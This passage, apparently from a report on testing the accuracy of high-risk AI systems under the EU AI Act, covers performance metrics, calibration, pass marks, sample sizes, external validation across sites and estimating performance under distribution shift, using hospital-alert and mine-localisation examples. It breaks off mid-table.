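Average accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, as the comparison of hospitals A and B showed. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. An app that never reported any cancer could score about the same. The paper also points out that "accuracy" in the AI Act does not mean this statistic. The European Commission has told the standards bodies to read it as the system's ability to perform its task. Providers must list and justify their metrics in the technical documentation, but the Act does not specify which to use.

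Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, compare 32 performance measures. One of their criteria is whether a measure is "proper", which means that on average no incorrect set of probabilities can score better than the correct one. Accuracy generally fails this test, and so does F1, a popular combination of sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct. In the paper's example, a model's estimates of the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant were too low. Correcting them improved the strictly proper measures but made accuracy and F1 markedly worse.

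A test plan for a new site needs to measure both sensitivity, which is the share of true cases the system detects, and the share of its alerts that are correct. Sensitivity matters most where a missed case does the most harm. Van Calster and colleagues consider the share of correct alerts more clinically relevant, because a nurse who sees an alert does not know which patients will deteriorate. Label shift, a change only in how common the condition is, leaves sensitivity unchanged, so if sensitivity falls by more than chance would explain, something else has changed.

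Both measures should include timing in their definitions. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, argues that speed is part of accuracy wherever delay can cause harm. For a system that predicts deterioration, the plan could count only alerts that come at least two hours before the patient deteriorates and before a doctor has begun treatment. This rule would have exposed the weakness of the first Epic model.

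A system is **well calibrated** if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate. The simplest check is the observed/expected ratio, which is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too extreme (below 1) or not extreme enough (above 1). Van Calster and colleagues consider a calibration plot the most informative check. It shows predicted risk against observed frequency across the whole range, so it can reveal that a model overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones even when its average prediction is right.

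Suppose the alert system also displays a risk of 47% for patients with an alert and 2.4% for everyone else, and that these figures are correct at hospital A. Among 1,000 patients at hospital B, the system raises 128 alerts and predicts 128 × 0.47 + 872 × 0.024, or about 81 deteriorations. Only 40 occur, so the ratio of observed to predicted cases is 0.49 and the displayed risks are about twice as high as they should be. This error does not affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the system ranks patients and would be unchanged even if every probability were divided by 100. The ovarian tumour model had an excellent AUROC of 0.91 in a new group of 894 women, yet 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted.

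**Cost-weighted error.** None of these measures can tell a hospital whether it is better off with the system. Net benefit attempts to do so by subtracting false alerts from correct ones, after giving each false alert a weight w:

net benefit = π · sensitivity − (1 − π) · (1 − specificity) · w

Here π is the deterioration rate and w is the harm of a false alert divided by the benefit of a correct one. If staff would accept nine false alerts to get one correct one, w is 1/9. Having no system scores zero. The plan should also compare the system with treating every patient as high-risk.

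| Measure | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 25% |
| Observed/expected ratio | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients, w = 1/9 | 80 − 90/9 = 70 | 32 − 96/9 = 21 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients, w = 1/2 | 80 − 90/2 = 35 | 32 − 96/2 = −16 |

If staff will accept only two false alerts per correct one, hospital B is better off without the system, although hospital A still gains from it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object that any such weight assumes one can measure a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists deny. The objection is serious, but any alert threshold implies some exchange between missed patients and false alerts, even if the provider leaves out the formula. Writing down the weight at least lets doctors and patients dispute it.

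**Results by subgroup.** Averages can hide unequal performance, as the Epic model's results by age showed. Wiesbrock describes a system that is allowed to miss at most 1 in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses 2 in 100 million people with dark skin and far fewer with light skin, so it meets the requirement on average if the two groups are equally common. The pass mark should therefore apply to each group separately. Checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set with the right proportions by sex and by ethnicity can still misrepresent combinations such as Black women.

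Two further definitions can change a result more than the choice of measure. The first is the reference standard, the method that decides who was really ill. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested software that looks for diabetic eye disease in pictures from a cheap handheld camera. The same software output had a sensitivity of 97.3% when experts judged the handheld camera's pictures, but 79.6% when they judged wide-angle pictures and scans that showed much more of the retina.

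The other is how to count cases without a usable result. The same software rejected some pictures as too poor to read. Counting every rejected eye as an error lowered sensitivity from 79.6% to 64.5%. That is a worst case, since the system refers such patients to an eye specialist, but a provider that decides how to count them after the test can choose between two very different figures.

### Setting the pass mark

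The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, given the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, but gives no figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers. A provider can base its pass mark on current practice, the state of the art or how much harm people will tolerate.

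The natural minimum for a pass mark is how well the task is done now. Schnurr, writing for the Brussels think tank CERRE with support from companies including Amazon and Microsoft, proposes the average accuracy of humans at the same task. If a conventional technical system is in common use and already does better than humans, that system's accuracy becomes the minimum. The rule is easy to apply where people agree on how to measure performance, and it prevents a new system from making things worse on average.

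But the comparison raises several difficulties. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with an average professional or the best one, and whether it has to win on one metric or on all of them. The standard also depends on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may need less accuracy. Some people would demand more from software than from humans because its decisions are harder to contest. Schnurr considers this argument but does not adopt it, because the risks and benefits are too different in kind to offset each other and the Act refers to the state of the art, not to an improvement on it.

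The state of the art becomes a stricter standard once good AI systems exist. Schnurr warns against defining it by the single best product, because that would immediately make every competitor unlawful and discourage investment. A level of accuracy should count only if it has been established for a reasonable time and is not exceptional. Distribution shift also makes it harder to compare rival systems. Published scores come from different populations, and Van Calster and colleagues advise against using them to compare models. The updated Epic model scored much better at some health systems than at others, so a rival could look better or worse depending on which of those scores the rival's provider quoted. A fair comparison therefore tests both systems on the same patients.

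Where nobody can measure accuracy well, or no alternative exists, Schnurr suggests that a system should be accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its users. This standard, tolerable harm, is the most direct of the three because it concerns what happens to people. Schnurr's wording is too strict, because every system that makes errors causes some risk, and too narrow, because the people at risk from a hospital alert are patients, who do not use it. A provider has to express tolerable harm in numbers. At hospital B, a sensitivity of 75% means ten missed patients per 1,000, and doctors and patients can discuss whether that is acceptable.

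An earlier trial of the eye software shows how much the choice of standard matters. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the original version in ten primary care clinics, with pass marks of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity that they had discussed with the FDA. The software found 173 of 198 people with the disease, an adjusted sensitivity of 87.2%, and the FDA authorised it. This sensitivity was higher than that of present practice, since earlier studies had put the figure for eye doctors' examinations at 33%, 34% and 73%, but below the 97% that an almost identical system had reached on a laboratory data set.

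The later version for the handheld camera had a per-patient sensitivity of 81.5%, below the standard set by its predecessor. Schnurr would allow an exception in such a case if the provider proves that other benefits outweigh the lower accuracy. The researchers in the 2024 trial made a similar argument, calculating that the cheaper system finds more disease overall if it reaches at least 1.07 times as many patients. That is plausible because some clinics could not afford the first camera, but the trial did not measure how many more patients the system would reach. The software also missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease.

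Van Calster and colleagues reject minimum sensitivities altogether. They write that a seemingly reasonable demand to find at least 90% of cancers can require very different decision thresholds, depending on the disease rate and the specificity. A provider could even meet it by raising an alert for everyone. This is a good reason never to set a sensitivity mark alone, but such marks are still worth keeping because they are easy to understand and check. The plan can add a limit on false alerts and require a positive net benefit.

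Suppose nurses at hospital B, using a paper score, now catch 70% of deteriorating patients in time, and the hospital wants a clear improvement. The plan could require a sensitivity of at least 75%, at least 20% of alerts to be correct (no more than four false alerts for each correct one) and a positive net benefit at the weight the staff have chosen. The AI Act does not specify whether the estimate or the whole confidence interval has to meet the pass mark, so the plan must specify which. In the 2018 eye trial, the estimated sensitivity of 87.2% was above the 85% pass mark, but the 95% interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not show at that level of confidence that the true sensitivity was above the mark.

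### Calculating the sample size

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For a proportion such as sensitivity, a reliable version is the Wilson interval. If the system finds a share p of n ill patients, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If the system finds 80 of 100 patients who deteriorate, the interval for sensitivity is about 71% to 87%, which does not show a sensitivity of 75%. If it finds 320 of 400, the estimate is still 80%, but the interval narrows to about 76% to 84% and the system passes. Only patients who deteriorate count towards n. They make up 4% of patients at hospital B, so reaching 400 takes about 10,000 patients there, compared with 4,000 at hospital A. Those 10,000 patients would produce about 1,280 alerts, 320 of them correct. The interval for the share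 of correct alerts is roughly 23% to 27%, above the 20% pass mark.

Even 400 ill patients are a gamble, because a good system can have bad luck. To pass, it has to find at least 317 of them. If its true sensitivity is 80%, this happens only about two times in three. The standard formula for the number of ill patients needed is

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the pass mark, p₁ is the sensitivity the provider expects, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of passing. With 75% and 80% the answer is about 740 ill patients, or some 18,500 patients at hospital B. The planners of *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* needed only 171 people with the disease, because they expected 85% against a minimum of 75%. Halving the gap from ten points to five more than quadruples the number.

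Calibration needs its own sample size calculation. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, an article about surgery for ovarian cancer, gives sample sizes for estimating the observed/expected ratio to within about 0.1 either way. The estimate needs 1,538 patients for outcomes that affect 20% of patients and 18,839 for outcomes that affect 2%. The same formula gives about 9,200 patients for hospital B's rate of 4%, so the 10,000 would be enough for this check.

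Estimating the calibration slope precisely can require a larger sample than any other measure. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculated sample sizes for testing a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. The AUROC required 347 patients, the observed/expected ratio 423, and the calibration slope 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The study must meet the largest of these requirements, so it must recruit 949 patients, or 999 if 5% are likely to have missing data.

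These figures are well above the traditional rule of thumb. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues regard such rules as only a starting point because precision also depends on the model and the setting. In their simulations of tests with 100 patients, a perfectly calibrated model often looked badly wrong. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30%. Many published validation studies are too small, and the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI now requires researchers to justify their sample sizes, as *powerROC* (2025) notes.

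All these calculations need a guess at the performance the test is meant to measure. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) replace the single guess with a range of plausible values and simulate many possible tests. The planner can then ask for a 90% chance that the interval will be narrow enough, rather than only that it be narrow enough on average. They also calculate the chance that a test will correctly identify whether it is best to use the system, treat everybody or treat nobody. In their covid-19 example, basing the sample size on this decision required considerably fewer patients than basing it on precise calibration. That would suit a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, but a provider that has promised a sensitivity of 75% still has to show that the system achieves it.

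Applying the pass mark to each subgroup separately requires more patients. If the 75% mark applies to four age groups with equal numbers of ill patients, the test needs 1,600 ill patients, or 40,000 patients at hospital B. If the youngest group supplies only 5% of the ill patients, the test needs 200,000 patients to include 400 ill patients from that group. A system is also more likely to fail by chance when it must pass in every group. With 400 ill patients in each group and a true sensitivity of 80% in every group, the system passes in all four only about one time in five.

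Few hospitals could run such a test alone. A provider can pool similar hospitals or recruit more people who are likely to be ill, as Abràmoff and colleagues did in 2018. This recruitment makes the measured share of correct alerts too high, so the provider must recalculate it with the real deterioration rate. The provider can also set pass marks only for a few groups where it has a specific reason to expect a difference, and publish the wide intervals for the rest.

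### Fixing the plan before the results arrive

The confidence interval protects against a lucky result only if the provider chose the measure and the pass mark beforehand. Suppose a system's true performance is exactly at the pass mark on five unrelated measures. It has a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat the mark on each measure, but about a 12% chance of appearing to beat it on at least one. A provider that looks at all five and reports the best has made a false pass almost five times as likely. Trying several alert thresholds on the test data and keeping the best also makes a false pass more likely, as does adding patients until the interval clears the mark.

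Moving the pass mark is worse, because a provider that sees an interval of 76% to 84% and then sets a requirement of 75% has run a test it could not fail.

Van Calster and colleagues call such practices "performance hacking" and recommend that researchers publish their protocols in advance. Abràmoff and colleagues registered their 2024 trial publicly and had an outside research company manage it. A provider can still explore its results for unexpected problems, as long as it labels those analyses as unplanned. If the system fails and the provider adjusts it, the next test needs new patients, because the old ones have helped shape the system.

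## Testing on sites, devices, people and periods kept out of training

Randomly splitting data into training and test sets cannot show how a system will perform at a new hospital, so developers can simulate the move to a new setting by keeping whole hospitals, devices, people or periods out of training and testing only on those. Researchers use the term "external validation" for testing a finished model on labelled data from a setting absent from training.

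### Choosing what to keep out

The developer should keep out of training whatever will be new once the system is in use. For a system that will be sold to other hospitals, that means whole hospitals. With data from five hospitals, the developer can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this until each has been the test site once. This leave-one-site-out method gives five results, and their spread is often more informative than their average. But each round tests a different model, and the product is usually a sixth, trained on all five hospitals. The method therefore evaluates the way the models are trained, and the product still needs a test at a hospital that had no part in its development.

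*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes such a test for a model that detects weak heart function from electrical recordings. The developers had data from ten sites in three US health systems and set aside three sites, one from each system, with 4,092 patients. The test measures how well the model performs at new sites within those systems, but not in a fourth system, where equipment and clinical practices may differ more.

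The same reasoning applies to devices and people. If deployers will buy newer wristbands, the test should use a type of wristband that wasn't used to collect the training data. To test on a new period, the developer trains on earlier data and tests on later data. Hospital A could train its alert on patients discharged by the end of 2024 and test it on those admitted from January 2025, leaving out anyone whose stay spans both years. A random split across both years would let the model train on data from the same period it is tested on.

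Developers must also not use the held-out cases to choose settings or alert thresholds. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten test problems with real distribution shifts, uses separate data for these choices. In its wildlife problem, developers train the model on photos from one set of automatic cameras, tune it on photos from a second set, and run the final test on photos from a third.

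### How information leaks through a split

Suppose the alert system scores each patient every hour. A five-day stay produces 120 records, and a random 80:20 split of records puts about 96 in training and 24 in the test. A flexible model can use an unusual mix of age and blood values to match the test records to the same patient's training records, and repeat the outcome found there. It can then score well on the test by memorising patients, without having learned to predict deterioration.

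Overlapping time windows make the leak between training and test data worse. If each record summarises L hours and the window moves forward by s hours at a time, neighbouring records share (L − s)/L of their data. With a 24-hour window and hourly steps, they share about 96%, so most test records have a near-copy in training. Assigning each person's records entirely to training or testing prevents this. Data leakage is common, and a review by Kapoor and Narayanan covering eighteen fields found that it was the most frequent cause of results that other researchers could not reproduce.

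Testing on people kept out of training is not enough if the outcome is closely tied to the site. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) examined software that recognises Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. Of 133 diagnostic labels, 98 came from sites that contributed only patients or only healthy people, so a model could do well by recognising the site. The researchers checked this by shuffling the diagnoses. When they shuffled across all sites, performance fell to about chance, as it should. When they shuffled only within each site, most of the apparent performance remained, although only the 35 labels from the one site with both patients and healthy people could change. Within that site, the AUROC was 0.668, with a wide interval that included chance. Any provider that pools data from several sites can run the same check with little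 effort.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. No patient had images in both the training and test sets. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the two institutions together and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

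The study's other figures suggest that the pooled model did about as well in Indiana as at the sites that supplied its training data, although the study is often cited as an example of performance collapsing at a new hospital. The model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The interval around the Indiana score is wide, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The score of 0.931 on the two sites' combined images was misleading because the model could raise it by telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they varied only the pneumonia rates in the training data. A tenfold difference in rates between the two hospitals raised the pooled score, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

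### Location-finding in two mines

The most complete recent example of a staged test comes from mining. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) tested software that locates people in mines, where satellite navigation does not work. A neural network learns to recognise each stretch of tunnel from the slight distortions that ore and rock cause in the Earth's magnetic field, as measured by a smartphone's magnetic sensor. The researchers used an old silver mine, with 95 combinations of place and walking direction, and a former uranium mine, with 40.

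Their measure was precision, averaged over places. For each place, it is the share of the software's "you are here" answers that are right. The test had four stages, each harder than the last:

1. A random split of the same recordings.
2. A phone that supplied no training data.
3. A person who supplied no training data, carrying a phone that supplied none either.
4. The same unchanged models 34 months later, with that person and a phone that was not yet on sale when training took place.

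In the silver mine, the researchers trained 112 configurations (combinations of inputs and settings) at each of the first three stages. Median precision was 0.992 with the random split, 0.797 with a new phone and 0.532 with a new person. For the same configuration, the random split overestimated precision by a median of 0.14 for the new phone and 0.41 for the new person. The uranium mine showed the same pattern, with its best models reaching 0.999, 0.826 and 0.611 respectively.

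Overlap between records explains part of the gap. At the usual setting, each record covered 700 sensor readings and began one reading after the previous record, so neighbouring records shared 99.86% of their data. Moving the start by 100 readings instead of two lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.256, though some of that drop came from having fewer training records. Platte and colleagues therefore report the random-split score only as an upper bound, and always with the overlap. The random split also made worse designs look better. In the uranium mine, adding the phone's tilt to the magnetic data raised precision by a median of 0.010 in the random split but lowered it by 0.202 on a new phone.

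The study trained the same neural network configuration many times, because the random starting values and data order make results vary. With K places, a random guess has an average precision of 1/K. A configuration passes if the 5% quantile of its average precision, the value that 95% of trainings exceed, is more than k times 1/K. The deployer chooses k, and the study used 5 and 10. The retest after 34 months added a second condition, because only 42 of the 95 places were still accessible. In 95% of trainings, the software had to direct fewer than 28% of its answers to the inaccessible places, which is half the share expected from guessing.

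The average is a poor basis for the decision, as one configuration shows. Of 77 training runs, 34 produced models that always named the same place and had a precision of 0.0003. The other 43 ranged from 0.067 to 0.746. The mean precision was 0.325, about 31 times the chance level of 0.0105, and easily passed a statistical test against chance. But the configuration failed because the 5% quantile was 0.0003, far below chance.

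A provider that trains one model, freezes it and tests it would notice a collapse at once, so this rule is more useful to providers whose customers retrain the system locally, as with the second Epic sepsis model. These providers are in effect selling a training procedure and need to know how often it goes wrong, which takes a fair number of repeats. The chance that all n trainings score above the true 5% quantile is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The worst of 59 results is therefore a lower bound for the 5% quantile at 95% confidence. For the mine software, 59 trainings would take 22 hours on a graphics processor.

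The main candidate passed the retest. Over 299 trainings, the 5% quantile of its precision was 0.392, above the threshold of 10/42, or 0.238. But a precision of 0.39 means that, averaged over places, about six in ten answers were wrong, and half of the wrong answers were at least four tunnel sections away. That is a poor result for someone lost underground. A multiple of chance is a lenient threshold when there are many possible answers, and the researchers also applied the rule after they had the data. The form of the rule is worth copying, but a threshold based on current practice or tolerable harm would be better.

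With the best set of inputs, median precision fell from 0.656 for the new person in the original campaign to 0.187 in the retest, a loss of 47 percentage points. Platte and colleagues divided this loss into three parts according to where it came from.

| Cause | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 53 of the 95 places were no longer accessible and counted as zero | 23.5 |
| Answers one section away from the recorded place | 21.4 |
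| Remainder | 2.1 |

The first part is arithmetic. Precision on the 42 remaining places was 0.422, and 0.422 × 42/95 is 0.187. The second part is harder to interpret. The original markers were gone and the researchers reconstructed their positions from plans, so some answers may have counted as wrong only because a boundary had moved. Counting neighbouring sections as correct allows for this, but it also accepts some real mistakes and raises the score even for random guesses. The researchers defend only an upper limit of about 23 points for the effect of real changes in the magnetic signals, including any effect of the newer phone's sensor.

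The study's one serious weakness is that only two people walked each mine. The 0.41 gap for a new person was therefore measured on very few people, and the 299 training runs don't fix this because they all used the same recordings. Even the choice of places affects the results more than the randomness of training does. Resampling the 42 places moved the 0.39 by about 0.08 in either direction, several times the spread between training runs.

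### How large the losses are elsewhere

WILDS made losses of this kind widely known. In its tissue-slide problem, a model trained to find tumours in images from three hospitals was 93.2% accurate on new images from those hospitals and 70.3% accurate on images from another hospital. All ten problems showed a clear loss, but Koh and colleagues chose them for that reason, so the results do not show how often large losses occur. The paper also lists realistic shifts that did not cause an appreciable drop, including changes of location when predicting weapon possession in police stops and when recognising objects for automated driving.

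A model may score lower at hospital B than at the hospital where it was trained only because B's patients are harder to predict. To check this, a developer can train a second model partly on B's patients and test both models on other patients from B. If the second model has a sensitivity of 80% and the original 70%, the shift lowered the original's sensitivity by ten percentage points, and retraining should help. If both reach 70%, the shift did not cause the lower score.

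A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how hard the test set is. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, retested photo-recognition models on new photographs. Researchers had for years compared such models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The new test set had 10,000 photographs from the same website and period, collected by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. If years of tuning on the old test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed.

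Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this difficulty to the selection of photographs. The retest had matched old and new photographs by the share of human workers who agreed with the label. With few workers per photograph, that share is noisy, and new photographs that seemed equally easy were harder on average. After correction, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Because selection can accidentally make a test harder, a provider that collects data at a second hospital should check that its staff select and label cases in the same way as at the first.

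Newer models have reduced some of these losses without removing them. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a very large image model scored 88.4% on ImageNet and 81.4% on the retest, where the 2019 trend line would have predicted about 78%. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) started with a model already trained on a vast number of captioned pictures and improved on the 2020 results for wildlife photographs. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the tissue-slide problem with the original type of network and found much the same loss as before.

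| Test | Year | Familiar setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, other hospitals (accuracy) | 2020 | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| | 2026 | 96.6% | 78.7% and 67.3% |
| Animals in photographs, other cameras (F1) | 2020 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| | 2026 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet and its retest, best or recent model (accuracy) | 2019 | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| | 2025 | 88.4% | 81.4% |

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 medical imaging algorithms with both internal and external results. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data. The loss was at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 algorithms and at least 0.10 for 21. Yu and colleagues found no study feature associated with the size of the loss, so a provider can't assume that its own design will protect it. The review covers only published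 external tests, and developers who got bad results may not have published them.

In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) looked for later studies and found only six that qualified, having rejected 211 of 318 records for lack of external validation. The median loss in AUROC on external data was only about 0.03. But one system for detecting neck fractures lost much of its specificity in older accident patients, falling from 94% to 70%, while its sensitivity barely changed (85% and 86%). The share of patients without a fracture who were wrongly flagged therefore rose fivefold, from 6% to 30%.

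A small loss in AUROC can also accompany a large loss in sensitivity. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a chest X-ray system on 5,992 cases from 13 Thai hospitals. Mean AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.970. For collapsed lung tissue, the AUROC was still 0.983, but the system found just 67% of the 118 cases and would have missed a sensitivity target of 75%. The system still ranked the images well, but its threshold no longer suited them.

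*When Validation Fails* (2025) tested a model that predicts blood pressure from hospital records. When the model used only inputs that both hospital databases recorded, its R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, fell from 0.214 on the database used for training to −0.115 on the other. A negative R² is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Missing inputs could not explain this failure. The relation between the inputs and blood pressure seems to have differed between the databases, which would be concept shift.

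Larger models still encode which medical centre an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models that developers use as a starting point for software that reads tissue slides, and all ten encoded this information strongly. When a model misdiagnosed an image, the wrong diagnosis tended to match that of other images from the same centre. A later evaluation of 20 such models, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found none fully robust to a change of centre.

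### What one new site shows about the next

Testing the alert at one new hospital can show that it does not work everywhere, but can hardly prove that it does. If the alert passes on 10,000 patients at hospital B, the provider knows its sensitivity there to within about four points, but not how much sensitivity varies between hospitals.

Performance can vary across sites much more for one output of a system than for another. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) held out each of eight research centres in turn. One part of the system predicted who would decline sooner, and its C-index, a measure related to the AUROC, stayed between 0.904 and 0.968. Another part estimated a starting point for each patient's decline, and its R² ranged from 0.034 to 0.620. The size of the centre made no difference. A provider that tested at only one centre could have judged the second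 part useful or worthless, depending on the centre.

With results from k sites, a rough 95% range for the next similar site is

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

where s is the standard deviation between sites and t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the eight Alzheimer's centres this gives about 0.88 to 1.00 for the C-index and −0.16 to 0.79 for R². Suppose the alert's sensitivity averages 80% across the hospitals tested, with a standard deviation of four points:

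| Hospitals tested | Range for the next hospital |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% ± 62 points (no information) |
| 3 | ± 20 points |
| 5 | ± 12 points |
| 10 | ± 9.5 points |
| 20 | ± 8.6 points |
| Unlimited | ± 7.8 points |

Five to ten hospitals are a reasonable target on these figures, since testing at more than ten adds little. Because the hospitals really do differ, only a test at the next hospital could show whether sensitivity reaches 75% there, however many others are tested first.

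The formula assumes that results follow a bell curve and that the next hospital resembles those tested. The calculation behind the 59 trainings does not need the bell curve. To be 95% confident that the system would do better at 80% or more of similar hospitals than at the worst one tested, a provider must test it at 14 hospitals. Raising that share to 95% takes 59 hospitals. No formula removes the assumption that the next hospital resembles those tested. Results from ten university hospitals are little evidence of how the system would perform at a rural one, so the provider should choose test sites that cover the range in its list of conditions of use.

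A provider can learn more from each site by finding out which patients account for the drop in performance. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model, which learns what typical patients in the source data look like, to sort an external hospital's patients into familiar and unfamiliar ones. The researchers held out each hospital in turn and found that results on the familiar patients could change the conclusion drawn from the overall score. If the alert does well on familiar patients at hospital B but badly on the very old, its performance at the next hospital will depend largely on how many very old patients are there. If it does badly on familiar patients too, the likelier causes are differences in equipment, medical practice or the definition of the outcome, and the provider should check for these at the next hospital before selling to it.

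### When only one site has data

A developer with data only from hospital A can still run a better test than a random split. It can train on earlier years and test on the latest one, or hold out a ward, a type of monitor or the patients of one group of doctors. The mine study found large drops in performance within a single mine, so these tests can expose a fragile model early. They can't reveal the effect of anything common to all of hospital A, such as its laboratory, its rules for ordering blood tests or its way of recording deterioration. Passing them shows only that the model can handle changes inside hospital A, and the provider should describe the result that way.

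The provider can then limit the intended purpose to hospital A, or test the model at a second hospital, B. The test may not require moving any patient records. Hospital B can run the frozen model on its own past patients and return four counts for each age group: correct alerts, false alerts, missed patients and stable patients without an alert.

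## Estimating performance at a new site that has no labelled data

A hospital can only count correct and false alerts if it knows which past patients deteriorated, and many sites don't know this. A hospital may have opened recently or never have recorded deterioration the way the system defines it. Similarly, a lender entering a new country receives applications long before it learns who repays. In these cases, the provider has labelled source data but only inputs from the target site, and it must use them to estimate the error rate there.

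Hospital C can supply its patients' ages, pulses and laboratory results, but not their outcomes. 60% of its patients are 65 or older, compared with 20% at hospital A, where the developers trained the alert system.

### Detecting a difference

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The simplest kind compares one input at a time. In samples of 1,000 patients from each hospital, about 200 of A's and 600 of C's are 65 or older, a gap that chance would almost never produce. For a measurement such as pulse, testers often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Testing many inputs makes a false alarm more likely. With 26 independent inputs and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one is 74%, so testers usually divide the 5% by the number of inputs.

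Tests that compare one input at a time miss changes in how inputs combine. Hospital C could have the same ages and the same pulses as hospital A overall, but with fast pulses mostly among older patients. A classifier trained to tell source from target can find such differences. The tester pools the patients, records which hospital each came from, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If the hospitals differ only in age group, the best rule guesses C for older patients and A for younger ones. This is right for the 80% of A's patients who are younger and the 60% of C's who are older, or 70% overall if the samples are the same size. With 2,000 patients in the test half, accuracy above about 52% would be unlikely by chance.

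If a classifier can tell the two hospitals' data apart almost perfectly, the tester should suspect a fault in the data. For example, one hospital may record temperature in Fahrenheit and the other in Celsius. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) covers cases where data faults like this occur together with population changes, which most earlier work on performance estimation leaves out.

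A detected shift does not always lower performance. With 100,000 patients from each hospital, a difference of 0.2 years in average age would usually be statistically significant but would hardly ever matter. A shift can even improve performance. If older patients are harder to predict, the system would make fewer errors at a hospital where only 5% of patients are 65 or older, even though that hospital differs clearly from hospital A. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, note that the size of a shift is often not consistently related to the loss of accuracy.

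The opposite mistake, missing a real drop in performance, is more dangerous. Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, cannot be detected from input data alone. If another hospital's patients matched hospital A's exactly in age and readings but had different outcomes, the classifier would score 50% and every test would pass, yet the alert could still be wrong far more often.

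### Importance weighting

If the shift affects only the mix of patients, the provider can estimate the error at hospital C by reweighting the results from hospital A. Let m(x) be the average loss among patients with inputs x, and let p_S and p_T be the source and target distributions of the inputs. Then

E_T[ℓ] = Σ p_T(x) · m(x) = Σ p_S(x) · [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · m(x) = E_S[w(X) · ℓ]

The ratio w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x) is the **importance weight**, which measures how much more common patients with features x are at the target hospital than at the source hospital. The derivation uses the same m(x) for both hospitals, which is correct only under covariate shift.

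| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All patients |
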